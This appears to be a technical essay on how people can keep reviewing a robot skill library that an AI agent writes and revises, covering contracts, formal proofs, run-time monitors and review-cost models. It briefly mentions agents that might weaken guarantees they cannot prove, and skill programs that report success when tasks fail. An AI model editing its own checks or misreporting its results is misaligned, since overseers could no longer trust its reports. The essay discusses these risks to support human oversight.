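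### Which reviews survive a change

A review should remain valid as long as everything it relied on stays the same. Someone who reads a function relies on its code and on the descriptions of the functions it calls. A test relies on the code of the function and of everything it calls, directly or indirectly, as well as on the primitives and the robot. A change can therefore make the test results out of date while the reading remains valid.

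After a change to f, this gives a rule for any other function g:

- The reading of g survives if the code of g is the same and everything it needs from f is still true.
- The test results for g survive if f isn't in C(g) and the test didn't run f before or alongside g.
- Approval to use g on the robot requires both, so it is suspended until someone has renewed whichever part has lapsed.

The rule is strict about re-testing because a small edit deep in the closure can change the robot's movements. It is less strict about rereading because nobody could reread every caller after every edit. This works only if the descriptions are accurate and complete, which is one reason to replace them with formal contracts.

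The table applies the rule to common changes. "Saved searches" are the typical requests whose retrieval results an auditor keeps for comparison.

| Change | Reviews of the function itself | Reviews of its callers | Other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a function | Needs a first review | It has none yet | Repeat saved searches |
| Change only the description | Tests survive; compare the code with the new description | Tests survive; reread if the new description promises less | Repeat saved searches |
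| Change the code but not the description | Reading and tests lapse | Reading survives if the description is still true; tests lapse | Repeat tests of sequences that include it |
| Merge functions with identical code and dependencies | Survive for the copy that remains | Survive once software has redirected the calls | Repeat saved searches |
| Merge functions by writing a new one | Lapse for all the old functions | Reading and tests lapse | Check the arguments of every call; repeat saved searches |
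| Move shared code into a helper | Reading survives if putting the helper's code back gives the old function; repeat the tests | Reading survives on the same condition; repeat the tests | Review the helper and list its callers |
| Delete a function | No longer needed | Lapse, because the code must change | Repeat saved searches |
| Replace a primitive, detector or robot part | Reading survives if the documented behaviour is the same; tests lapse | Same | Retest every function that relies on it |

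Software can apply most of this automatically. When someone approves a function, the system can store a *hash*, a short code that is calculated from a text and almost certainly changes if the text does. One hash covers the function's own code, another the descriptions of what it calls, and a third its whole closure, including the versions of primitives and models. If the third hash no longer matches, the earlier test results are no longer valid. If either of the first two has changed, someone needs to read the function again. A person or a test still has to check whether an unchanged description is true, because hashes only detect changes to the text.

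Software could also substitute 3 for `max_force` in the merged `place` function and compare the result with the old `place_cup`. The two match, so a reviewer who approved `place_cup` needs to check only that every call for a cup passes 3. A merge that also changed the order of the steps would fail this comparison and need a full review.

Tests can remain useful after the functions they were written for are gone. If the functions for placing a cup and placing a pan are merged, their old tests should be kept and updated to call the merged function, because they record what people expected each original function to do. The cup test should also measure force, since a sturdy cup might survive if the merged function mistakenly applies 8 newtons, and the test would then miss the error.

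Advice such as ASPIRE's needs a different record, because programs don't call it. The system can log which entries were in the prompt when the model wrote each program. If an entry later turns out to be wrong, the auditor can look up the programs it may have influenced. Some of those programs will have ignored the advice, but the auditor won't have to search every program.

An auditor can also make reviews lapse less often by asking for maintenance in batches. If an agent rewrites a helper three times in simulation before the next release to the robot, a person needs to review only the final version and its effects on callers. The earlier versions should stay in the history in case someone has to undo the last one.

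## Using contracts and proofs in place of reading

After a function changes, a reviewer can skip rereading its callers only if the function's description is still accurate and complete. A *contract* is a description precise enough for software to compare with other contracts. It lists a skill's preconditions and its *postconditions*, which are guaranteed to hold after the skill runs.

### Checking a grasp followed by a placement

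These are invented contracts for two functions from earlier sections:

```
pick_up(item)
  requires:    gripper open and empty; item in view
  guarantees:  item in the gripper
  may change:  arm, gripper, position of the item

place_on_surface(place_pose)
  requires:    object in the gripper;
               clear surface within 25 cm below place_pose
  guarantees:  object on the surface; gripper open and empty
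  may change:  arm, gripper, position of the object
```

The notation {P} A {Q} means that if P is true when A starts, then Q is true when A finishes. The composition rule for two functions is:

If {P} A {Q} and {R} B {S}, and Q implies R, then {P} A; B {S}.

Someone who trusts both contracts can therefore check the sequence without reading either function's code. The placement needs an object in the gripper, which the grasp guarantees. It also needs a clear surface, which the grasp's guarantees don't cover. But the surface isn't on the grasp's "may change" list, so if it was clear at the start, it is still clear when the placement begins. Together, the two functions require an open, empty gripper, a visible item and a clear surface, and they guarantee that the item ends up on the surface.

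The same check rejects `close_drawer` followed by `pick_up` if the contract for `close_drawer` correctly specifies that it leaves the gripper closed, because `pick_up` requires the gripper to be open.

But the contract for `place_on_surface` is missing a condition. The earlier code review showed that a held object's weight may trigger the 5-newton limit in mid-air, which makes the gripper drop the object. Software that compares the two contracts would still approve the sequence for a 600-gram pot, because the pot is in the gripper and the surface is clear.

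If someone adds the requirement that the held object weigh less than 400 grams, the sequence no longer passes the check, because `pick_up` guarantees nothing about weight. The program has to weigh the object first, or its author has to limit the task to items known to weigh less than that.

If a contract leaves out a requirement or a side effect, the software approves sequences that fail. Leaving out a guarantee is less dangerous, because the software then rejects some sequences that would have worked, and someone soon notices.

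### How contracts could limit the review work

With contracts, a reviewer of 27 functions reads 27 contracts and checks that each function meets its contract. Software compares the contracts for all 702 ordered pairs of functions. Adding a 28th function gives the reviewer one more contract to check and the software 54 more pairs. Longer sequences of functions need no separate approval, because the software can join their contracts one step at a time. If the agent rewrites a function and the new version meets the old contract, nobody has to reread the code that calls it.

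This is the main argument that review work could stay roughly in proportion to the number of functions. It assumes that the contracts are complete, that the code meets them, and that running a function has no effects outside its contract. The pot example shows what happens when a contract is incomplete. If an elbow nudged a bowl while a function ran, that would be an effect outside the contract.

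Contracts also tend to get longer towards the top of a library. A function such as `put`, which calls both functions above, has to pass on every requirement that it doesn't check or meet itself, including the weight limit and the clear surface. *Re:Form* (2025), a study of models that write verified programs, built test problems by chaining functions together. It notes that these programs needed specifications for constraints on the whole program and for the overlap between what the individual functions accept. A rule such as "never hand anyone a hot pan" has to apply to the whole robot, because permitted abilities can combine into a forbidden one.

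Some systems already store something like a contract. The SkillOps planner that Song and colleagues describe allows a step only if the previous skill's output meets the next skill's requirements. *Efficient Skill Grounding via Code Refactoring with Small Language Models* (2026) stores robot skills as code with their preconditions, expected effects and the particular robot's constraints. In *Towards Reliable Code-as-Policies* (2025), a solver checks each robot program against a specification of the task and sends any violations back to the model that wrote the program. However, a language model also writes the specification, so a program can pass by meeting an incorrect specification.

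### Proving that the code meets its contract

A machine-checked proof covers every case that the preconditions allow, while running `place_on_surface` 35 times tests 35 cases. *SkillForge* (2026) calls such proofs the strongest guarantee of correctness available in software engineering. In Dafny, a programming language designed for them, programmers write preconditions and postconditions into the source code, and a verifier checks the code against them.

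A proof about a robot function has to stop at the primitives. *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026), which is about verifying Rust programs, describes how to handle such a boundary. Programmers mark the functions there as external, and the verifier assumes their contracts are true without examining the code.

Suppose that, under the contract for `move_ee_guarded`, the arm stops when the force reaches the threshold or after moving the full distance. To prove that `place_on_surface` leaves the object on the surface, the verifier has to cover both cases. Without the 25-centimetre requirement, the proof fails in the second case because the gripper may open in mid-air, which is the fault a careful reader found earlier.

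In the other case, the result of the proof depends on how the primitive's contract defines the 5-newton force reading. If the contract specifies that the reading includes the held weight, the proof fails until someone adds a weight limit. If the contract wrongly attributes force only to contact with a surface, the proof succeeds even though the robot still drops the pot.

An auditor should start with the primitives' contracts, because there are usually few primitives, people supply them, and every function in the library depends on some of them. The contracts mustn't contradict one another, because a verifier can prove anything from contradictory assumptions.

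The main objection to proofs used to be that they took too much work to write, but that objection is now much weaker. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) reports that the best success rate for a single model on 782 Dafny verification tasks rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% in 2025. At least one of the models it tested succeeded on 96% of the tasks when their results were combined.

### VASO learns from counterexamples

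In *VASO*, Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) used formal checks to improve robot skills as well as to reject bad plans. Each skill consists of logical rules, a template that guides a language model in writing plans, and a *labelling function*, which translates the robot's commands and sensor readings into the terms of the rules.

The first rule for their ground robot, a Clearpath Jackal, is

G(people_observed → X stop).

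G means "always" and X means "at the next step", so whenever the robot observes people, it has to stop at the next step. Here is an invented plan that breaks the rule:

```
if not people_observed():
    forward()
    forward()
    forward()
```

This plan works every time in an empty corridor. But a *model checker*, a program that searches all the runs a model allows, can find a *counterexample*, here a run in which someone appears at the second step and the third command is still "forward". VASO turns the failure into a short message identifying the broken rule, and a language model uses it to revise the skill. The planner then writes a new plan from the revised skill, and the cycle repeats.

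Before generating any plan, VASO also uses the model checker to test whether every possible sequence of events would break at least one of the rules. If so, no plan could comply, and the language model has to rewrite the skill's own rule. In the experiments, 89% of first drafts passed this check, and 97% passed after one round of corrections.

Yang, Bhatt and colleagues tested VASO on the Jackal and a PX4 quadcopter, with 11 rules and 400 plans. A small model, GPT-5-nano, wrote the skills, and another, GPT-4o-mini, wrote the plans. The improved skills reached 97.2% compliance with the rules after fewer than 100 samples and under 20 minutes per skill. A method that revised an ordinary prompt instead of a structured skill levelled off at about 85%. Four of the skills, tested on requests that were not used to improve them, scored 92% to 100% on safety and completed 80% to 96% of the tasks.

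The safety score is the average share of rules that a plan satisfies, and the 97.2% appears to be such a score. The share of plans that break no rules could be noticeably lower. For example, if five rules applied to each plan, 14 plans in 100 could break one rule each and the average would still be 97.2%.

The proofs also depend on the labelling function, which a model writes and nobody verifies. If it labels a slow forward creep as "stop", the checker will approve a plan that never stops. Yang, Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that errors in this function can invalidate the guarantee. Hand-written versions gave about the same scores, so the automatic ones seem good enough for improving skills, but either version could still be wrong.

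An auditor should also ask which sensor readings the check varies. The stated goal is compliance under every behaviour of a modelled environment, but the method as described checks the automaton built from the plan and has no separate model of the environment.

VASO checks whole plans instead of using the composition rule, so every new plan needs its own check, even if it is built from skills that have already been improved. It also assumes that skills run one after another, which excludes a robot that drives while moving its arm.

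### Proofs for 123 software libraries

The largest demonstration so far comes from ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The project also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

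The project started from fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to find crashes. The researchers turned the expected result of each test into a statement about every input under 64 megabytes. Claude wrote the proofs, and the core of the Rocq proof assistant checked them.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs, covering 239 entry points, that the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. The proofs apply to single-threaded programs on a modelled RISC-V processor, with modelled Linux behaviour and a fixed amount of memory. They don't rule out other bugs in the libraries.

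A proof that a program won't crash would help a robot library less than it helps these libraries. When `pick_up` lowers the gripper with its fingers shut and knocks over a cup, the program still finishes normally, so it satisfies the no-crash property.

The starting point is still worth copying, though. An auditor could take a test that begins from one state, such as an open gripper above a cup, and generalize it to a statement about every state that meets the precondition. The result would still depend on the primitives' contracts.

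The proofs in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) average about 750,000 lines per entry point. Nobody will read them or needs to. In *AlphaProof Code* (2026), Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues describe agents that proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal in about 6.5 million lines. The paper is explicit that people do have to trust what these proofs rest on, which is about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor. At 200 lines an hour, the recommended pace for reviewing code, reading the 26,000 lines would take 130 hours and reading the proofs would take 32,500.

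### Libraries in which nobody has to read the proofs

Mathematicians have been building libraries on this principle for years. Mathlib, the main library for the proof assistant Lean, grows much as a skill library does, with new theorems that use old ones. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense while attempting a proof, because a small, verified checker rejects anything invalid and the model tries again.

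In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* presented the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. Claude wrote it in 11 days, proving 29,500 intermediate theorems in 13 million lines of Lean. The proof is more than five times the size of Mathlib, according to DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group that helped build the platform behind the project.

Some early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state. According to Anthropic, the agents succeeded with Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of theorem statements, which they use to decide what to prove next. An agent can use a theorem from the graph without reading its proof, just as a program could use a skill by relying on its contract.

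A person who wants to know what has been proved should read the final statement, the definitions it uses, and the *axioms*, which are statements that the checker accepts without proof. The Ethereum Foundation reviewed a Lean project about SP1, a system that produces proofs that RISC-V programs ran correctly. Its examination of the code starts with the axioms and lists what the project assumes and what it proves.

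In *Updates*, gasstationmanager (2026) recommends keeping theorem statements in their own directory and checking the proofs against it. Human experts can sign off on the statements in a registry that gasstationmanager runs. A robot skill library could apply this practice directly by keeping its contracts in files that the agent can't edit. Otherwise, an agent that fails to prove a guarantee might weaken it.

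The comparison has limits, because theorems have no side effects. Using one theorem doesn't affect any other, whereas running `close_drawer` changes the gripper's state for whatever runs next. Lean's checker can also find every proof that breaks when someone changes a definition, but finding the functions affected by replacing a robot's finger pads takes physical tests.

### What a proof leaves open on a robot

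The Jackal's rule applies only to people *observed* by the robot's detector, which processes camera images. If the detector misses someone in a dark coat, the robot can drive into them without breaking the rule. The proof covers what the program does with the detector's output, but someone has to measure how often that output is correct in the lighting and surroundings where the robot will work.

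Timing also means that the robot can follow the rule without achieving the result people want. The Jackal's speed limit in these tests was 0.5 metres per second. If one step lasts a second, the robot can travel almost half a metre between observing someone and receiving the command to stop, and then it still has to brake.

Physical contact is even harder to verify, because whether a cup is securely in the gripper depends on friction, the exact position of the fingers and how full the cup is. No proof about the code can establish those facts, so a guarantee such as "item in the gripper" amounts to a claim about how often the grasp works.

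Guarantees of this kind weaken as sequences get longer. Suppose function i fails to meet its contract with probability at most εᵢ whenever its preconditions hold. The probability that a sequence of k functions succeeds is then at least

1 − (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₖ).

If a sequence calls 12 functions that each fail at most 5% of the time, their failure rates add up to at most 60%, so the sequence is only guaranteed to succeed 40% of the time. If the failures are independent and each function fails exactly 5% of the time, the sequence's success rate is 0.95¹², or about 54%. A contract should therefore state a function's measured success rate and the conditions of the measurement, so that software can add up the failure rates when it checks a sequence.

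Then there is the question of whether the rule expresses what its author wanted. One of the rules for VASO's quadcopter is

F(linear_velocity = 0 and altitude = 0),

where F means "at some point". The purpose is presumably to make the drone land. But a drone that starts at rest on the ground satisfies the rule before it takes off, so a plan that never lands could pass. A better version would be

G(linear_velocity > 0 → F(linear_velocity = 0 and altitude = 0)),

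which says that whenever the drone is moving, it later comes to rest on the ground. The two formulas look similar, and a model checker would work equally well with either.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs get easier to produce, specification and modelling become the bottleneck. In one case they discuss, Claude Opus 5.5 translated a software toolkit into formal models and produced 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but note that it doesn't prove the code correct, since a proof covers only its own model and specification. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the technology but warns that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things. An auditor who sees the phrase in a skill's record should ask for the exact statement proved and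 the list of assumptions.

### Checks and limits while the robot runs

A *run-time monitor* tests a condition while the program is running. It can't cover situations that haven't happened yet, but it doesn't need a model of the whole world. Under VASO's instructions for writing skills, each skill should include such checks to enforce the global safety rules during execution.

The position of a check matters. In `place_on_surface`, it belongs between the descent and the release:

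```
move_ee_guarded(axis="z", distance=-0.25, force_threshold=5.0)
if not surface_reached():
    raise PlacementError("still holding the object")
set_gripper_width(0.085)
```

A check after the last line would only record that the object had fallen. The invented function `surface_reached` shouldn't rely on force alone, because the heavy pot would make it return the wrong result too. Comparing the gripper's height with the known height of the surface would provide separate evidence.

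Stopping with an error isn't always safe. A robot may be holding a hot pan over someone's hand, and a quadcopter can't switch off its motors in midair. The contract should therefore also describe the state after an error, such as "arm stationary, object still in the gripper", so that software can check whether the next function can start from that state.

*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) describes a scheme for limiting what a skill may do, for software agents whose skills combine written instructions with scripts. Each skill declares the capabilities it needs, such as reading files. A program analyses the scripts without running them to determine the most they could do. It can't analyse a language model's choices in the same way, so a gate checks every call the model makes and blocks any that uses a capability the skill didn't declare.

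The scheme also searches sequences of calls for violations. If a skill declares ten capabilities, each call can use one of the ten or something undeclared, so there are 11⁸, or about 214 million, possible sequences of eight calls. A computer can search them all because the search ignores everything about a call except its capability. Metere demonstrates the scheme on a sample skill, which shows that the parts work together but doesn't measure how much harm the scheme would prevent in use.

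In a robot library, access limits could help enforce the "may change" line of a contract. If `count_objects` has access only to the camera, it can't close the gripper, whatever code the agent writes for it. The limit has to also apply to every skill the function calls, directly or indirectly, or the function could still move the arm by calling another skill.

Such limits control commands but not their physical consequences. A function with permission to move the arm can still knock over a bowl, and two functions can combine their permissions in a way nobody wanted. A cap on speed and force in the arm's own controller helps with some of these cases, even if nobody predicted them, because it applies to every function and sequence, including those the agent hasn't written yet. However, an arm that moves slowly and gently can still spill hot soup.

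## Estimating the total review work and deciding when to stop growth

The time it takes to review a library depends on how many functions it has and how many combinations of them a person has to consider. A simple model needs two inputs, and both here are assumptions, not measurements. Suppose a reviewer spends 20 minutes on each function and another 5 minutes on each pair, to consider how the two might interact. For n functions, the total in minutes is

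T(n) = 20n + 5 · n(n − 1)/2.

| Review time | 27 functions | 270 functions |
|---|---|---|
| Functions only | 9 hours | 90 hours |
| Functions and every pair | 38 hours | 3,100 hours |

Reviewing the pairs takes as long as reviewing the functions once the library has nine functions, and longer after that. With 270 functions already stored, reviewing one more takes 20 + 5 × 270 = 1,370 minutes, or nearly 23 hours. Even if each pair took one minute instead of five, reviewing 270 functions and their pairs would still take almost 700 hours.

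The model counts each function once, but agents also rewrite functions. *Reconstruct, Practice, Go Real* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot system called RPG that practised 22 simulated tasks for 15 rounds. Its library grew from 15 entries to 38, through 23 additions and 66 modifications. Nine of the original entries were basic tools from an existing toolkit, and an agent had written the other six. Reviewing every version as it appeared would have meant 6 + 23 + 66 = 95 reviews, or about 32 hours at 20 minutes each. Waiting until practice ended would have left 29 skills to review, or about 10 hours, plus time for any basic tools that had changed.

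### Reducing the time spent on pairs

Several practices from earlier sections reduce the number of interactions that a person has to consider. The hours in this table follow from the assumptions in its second column:

| Practice | Assumption | 27 functions | 270 functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consider every pair | 5 minutes per pair | 38 hours | 3,100 hours |
| Let software discard most pairs | One pair in ten remains | 12 hours | 390 hours |
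| Divide the library into groups that never run together | 27 functions per group | 38 hours | 380 hours |
| Limit the states in which functions may leave the robot | Four states, 5 minutes each per function | 18 hours | 180 hours |
| Write contracts and let software compare them | 10 extra minutes per function | 14 hours | 135 hours |

Discarding nine pairs in ten saves a lot of time, but the total review time still grows with the square of the library's size. At 2,700 functions, the total would be about 31,000 hours, compared with 1,350 hours for contracts. To keep the work roughly proportional to the library's size, each new function must add a fixed number of checks.

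Contracts give the lowest total review work for 270 functions, but the estimate assumes that the contracts are complete. If the same arm does laundry and cooking, separate groups also require something to return it to a known state in between.

Merging or deleting functions reduces review time more than proportionally, because removing a function also removes every pair that includes it. Cutting the library from 270 functions to 135 would lower the time to review every pair from 3,100 hours to about 800, not counting the time to review the merges.

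### What a shared function saves

So far the model includes only the review work a library adds. The counterargument is that without shared functions, people would have to read much more code. In Zhang and colleagues' examples, programs written without the RATs library worked out the object's outline, its position and the grasp from basic operations every time, while programs written with the library called one or two functions instead.

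If 400 programs each contained their own code for locating objects, reviewing that code at 20 minutes per program would take 133 hours, compared with 20 minutes for one shared function. Few people would read 400 single-use programs that carefully, so without sharing, the code may never get a proper review.

A repair to a shared function also affects every program that calls it. RPG's skill for lifting objects, which several tasks relied on, was supposed to raise the gripper by 6 centimetres, but raised it by about 5 and reported the full distance. In a comparison of two versions of the library, 12 of 13 calls to this skill failed before the repair, and all 11 calls succeeded afterwards.

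There is some direct evidence that shared functions help human readers. Wang, Neubig and Fried (2024), in *TroVE*, describe a system that writes Python programs and saves functions for later ones. They asked six people to judge whether programs that answered questions about Wikipedia tables were correct:

| What the programs used | Average time per program | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Basic functions only | 25.5 seconds | 77% |
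| New functions written for each program | 30.7 seconds | 88% |
| Functions shared between programs | 17.5 seconds | 87% |

Both kinds of named function made people more accurate, but only the shared ones made them faster. With six participants, the sizes of these effects are uncertain. Checking a table lookup is also easier than predicting where a robot arm will go.

If reviewing a function takes *a* minutes and saves *s* minutes in each program that calls it, the time saved equals the review time after *a/s* programs. At the 8 seconds saved in this experiment, a 20-minute review takes 150 programs to break even. If each robot program would otherwise contain code that takes 5 minutes to check, the same review breaks even after four. Whether sharing functions saves review time therefore depends on how often agents reuse what they store.

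### How often agents reuse stored code

In mathematics, agents have reused very little of what they store. *Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) examined two systems whose designers had reported better results from growing libraries. One of them, LEGO-Prover, writes proofs for a proof checker and stores *lemmas*, small theorems that later proofs can use. It had learned more than 20,000 lemmas. In the released records of its successful attempts, the model was given 1,233 of them, and only one appeared word for word in two solutions.

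The other system, TroVE, had 15 learned functions in its libraries after 3,201 maths questions. Correct solutions reused only two of them, which test for prime numbers and perfect squares, and did so three times in total. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that the questions were too varied, and that Python's standard libraries already covered what the questions had in common. The reading experiment doesn't conflict with this result, because the people in it were checking answers about tables.

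Later work mostly strengthened the criticism. In *LLM Library Learning Fails*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025) ran LEGO-Prover with newer models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini. This time, no lemma appeared word for word in two successful proofs, and they found no sign that the model adapted the same lemma for several problems. LEGO-Prover also used about 6 to 14 times as much computation per attempt as a simpler method, and its advantage disappeared when both were given the same amount of computation.

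*A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH* (Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues, 2025) corrected an error in how TroVE's software chose its final answer, which raised its accuracy from 22% to 25%. But a method with no library scored 24% when it was allowed the same 15 model calls per question. TroVE's designers had reported 20% for their system and 12% for the method without a library. Both follow-up studies share an author with the 2024 paper, so they aren't independent confirmation. Current models are also much stronger than the ones they tested.

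Reusing code is more useful for robots, because almost every task involves finding and moving something. RATs called at least one stored function in nearly all of its 400 test runs. But that count doesn't measure how much code an agent rewrites when it starts a new task.

*ReSkill* (Sun, Li and colleagues, November 2026) measured how often functions were repeated across robot programs that Claude Opus 5.5 writes and revises. It compared the functions in each program's task-specific part. Of 611 such functions in ten programs, 19% were identical to a function with the same name in another program. For four tasks added later, 39% of 345 functions were identical. The rest either shared a name with a function in another program but had different code, or had no counterpart.

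These figures probably understate reuse because they leave out most of the code. A typical program had 578 functions, while the task-specific parts of all ten programs had only 611 combined.

Skipping the identical functions in the four later tasks would cut the review work from 115 hours to about 70. But those functions would still need new tests if they call different versions of a helper. ReSkill also copies functions from one program into another, so repairing one copy leaves the others unchanged. When a function's code changes but its name stays the same, a reviewer may mistake it for the version they already approved.

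Reviewing a skill saves later review work only when new programs run the reviewed code. It doesn't when a model reads a text skill and writes its own program, or when it imitates stored functions without calling them, as happened when the RATs library helped a robot lift an object with two arms. If only one in five programs that use a skill runs the reviewed code, the review takes 20 programs instead of four to save as much work as it required.

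### Which functions to review first

The RATs test runs show how unevenly an agent can use its library. Only 14 of the 27 learned functions ran at all, for a total of 5,169 calls. Zhang and colleagues list the most-used functions for each type of task, and adding those figures gives a minimum number of calls for each function:

| Function | Calls | Running share of all calls |
|---|---|---|
| `localize_and_verify_object_point_cloud` | 1,873 | 36% |
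| `localize_object_with_molmo_sam3` | At least 924 | 54% |
| `get_axis_aligned_pull_direction` | At least 799 | 70% |
| `execute_top_down_grasp_and_lift` | At least 372 | 77% |
| `push_object_closed` | At least 178 | 80% |

If each function takes 20 minutes to review, a reviewer could examine the functions behind four fifths of the calls in under two hours. Reviewing the 13 unused functions would take more than four hours.

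How often a skill runs during practice is a poor guide to how often it will run afterwards. `push_object_closed` ran only twice during practice but at least 178 times in the tests. An auditor who ranked skills by their practice records would have put it near the bottom of the list.

Call counts also ignore how much damage a function can do. A better measure of the value of reviewing a function is

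calls × chance that a fault affects a call × harm per fault ÷ review time.

Suppose two functions are equally likely to contain a fault and take equally long to review. One locates objects, runs 1,873 times a month, and causes a retry when it fails, which counts as a harm of 1. The other pours boiling water, runs twice a month, and could burn someone, which counts as a harm of 1,000. Multiplying monthly runs by harm gives scores of 1,873 and 2,000, so the reviewer should start with the function that pours water.

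Faults in rarely called functions are also less likely to show up in the records. A fault that affects 5% of calls would cause about 94 failures in 1,873 calls, and someone would probably notice. In a function called only twice, the same fault would have about a 10% chance of appearing at all.

This suggests the following order:

1. Review functions that could injure someone or cause lasting damage, however rarely they run, along with everything they call.
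2. Review the functions with the most calls, counting calls made through other functions.
3. Review functions that the robot's next tasks are likely to need.
4. Hide the remaining functions from the agent until someone has reviewed them.

Hiding an unused function is safer than assuming the robot will never need it. The RATs tests covered only opening, closing, picking, and picking and placing, but during practice the robot had also learned to slide objects such as a shoe and a speaker.

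### Freezing the library or learning on the job

Most of these systems stop adding functions before the robot begins its real work. A frozen library gives the reviewer a fixed body of code, but developers differ in how much they freeze:

| System | What stays fixed | What a language model still does during a task |
|---|---|---|
| RATs | The library | Plans, writes and revises the task program |
| RPG | The library and the model's instructions | Chooses skills and their arguments |
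| ReSkill | The whole program | Nothing |

If only the library is frozen, the model can still combine functions in an order that nobody has tested. Freezing the program limits the review to the sequences it can produce. ReSkill used a frozen program on a real robot and succeeded in 62 of 80 trials. A fixed program can still contain faulty interactions, as in four of the 18 failures, where it switched from one stage to the next too early or too late.

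A frozen program can also be too long for anyone to review in full. ReSkill's typical program has about 11,700 lines, which would take 58 hours to read at the recommended pace. People neither edited the code nor decided which versions to adopt.

Reviewing the changes would be more practical. A typical ReSkill revision altered three functions, which would take about an hour to review under the model's assumptions. However, there were 774 revisions, and only 150 of the 317 that Sun and colleagues could compare fairly raised the success rate. A reviewer would save a lot of work by waiting until the system had chosen a version, then comparing it with the last approved one.

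The final review should come after any adjustments for the physical robot. Before RPG's physical trials, its developers calibrated the coordinates and corrected the grasp position, and the adjusted system succeeded in all 30 trials. An approval given before those adjustments would have covered slightly different behaviour.

The main argument for learning on the job is that simulation leaves things out. *ACE-CaP-0* (2026) compares ways of developing a program that plugs in a charger. One program was practiced in simulation for ten rounds, then failed every trial on the real robot because it couldn't grasp the plug. The simulated images were cleaner than real ones, and the simulated depth camera didn't reproduce the real camera's blind spots at close range. An agent that worked on the real robot and used simulation only to answer particular questions produced a program that succeeded in all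 30 trials. Each method had only one development run, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

But an agent can learn from a real robot without a library that keeps growing in service. In the same project, the agent refined programs for eight tasks on the robot. The developers then froze the programs, which succeeded in 221 of 240 trials. During development, a person reset the scene at most ten times per task, not counting demonstrations.

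None of these four studies tests a library that grows while the robot does its regular work. Sun and colleagues write that improving directly on real robots would require automatic resets, reliable detection of success and affordable evaluation. The choice between freezing the library and letting it grow therefore rests mostly on practical reasoning. A robot that keeps learning might correct a mistake the same day, but with a function that nobody has read, while a robot with a frozen library may repeat the mistake until the next release.

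As a compromise, the agent could write temporary functions. When RATs gets stuck on one step during practice, a helper agent can practise that step separately and write a function for the next attempt. The function doesn't automatically enter the library. A robot in service could do the same and discard the function when the task ends. The temporary code would need the same limits on speed and force as any new task program, but it couldn't affect later tasks through the library. Developers could use records of these episodes to decide what the next release should include.

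### Signs that growth has outrun review

The cost model can predict roughly when a reviewer will fall behind. Suppose the reviewer has H minutes a week, the agent adds g functions a week, and the library already has n. The reviewer falls behind when

g(20 + 5n) > H.

A reviewer who has ten hours a week and receives five new functions a week reaches this point once the library has more than 20 functions. With contracts, at 30 minutes per function, the same reviewer would need two and a half hours a week, whatever the library's size. Modifications add review time in both cases.

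An auditor should also watch for signs in the running system:

- **More calls run unreviewed code.** Software can compare each function that runs with the version someone approved, then report the share of calls that match.
- **Reviewers predict programs less accurately.** Before a test, a reviewer can write down what the robot will do and how it will leave the scene. If these predictions get worse as the library grows, the reviews no longer give people enough understanding.
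- **Functions report success when tasks fail.** Late in ReSkill's development, 26 attempts at storing tools failed, and 24 of them had passed the program's own checks.
- **Repairs start to interfere with one another.** Wang, Jiang and colleagues warn that overlapping changes to shared skills become harder to combine as the number of tasks grows. RPG can also accept a change that costs a task one success in five, provided that the overall average rises.
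- **Behaviour changes when the functions don't.** RPG's largest gain in a single round, from 43.2% to 73.6%, came from new instructions to the model, with no change to any skill. A queue that lists only changed functions would have missed it.
- **New functions stop improving results.** If success on separate test tasks has levelled off, further growth adds review work for little benefit.

If most of the unreviewed functions are rarely used, the auditor can hide them and let the agent continue. If the backlog includes widely used helpers, it is safer to freeze those helpers and allow only new functions that call them, so additions don't force anyone to retest old callers.

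If the problems come from interactions between functions, the library should stop growing while someone writes contracts or divides it into groups. If reviewers can't predict what programs built entirely from approved functions will do, reviewing more single functions is unlikely to help. The developers can return to the last version whose behavior people could predict, or limit the robot to fixed programs tested from start to finish.

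If new functions no longer improve results, the developers lose little by not adding more. They should also test the current model without a library. In ASPIRE's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well without stored entries as with them. A robot that performs equally well using only primitives doesn't need a skill library, so there is none to review, but its new task programs still need checks.
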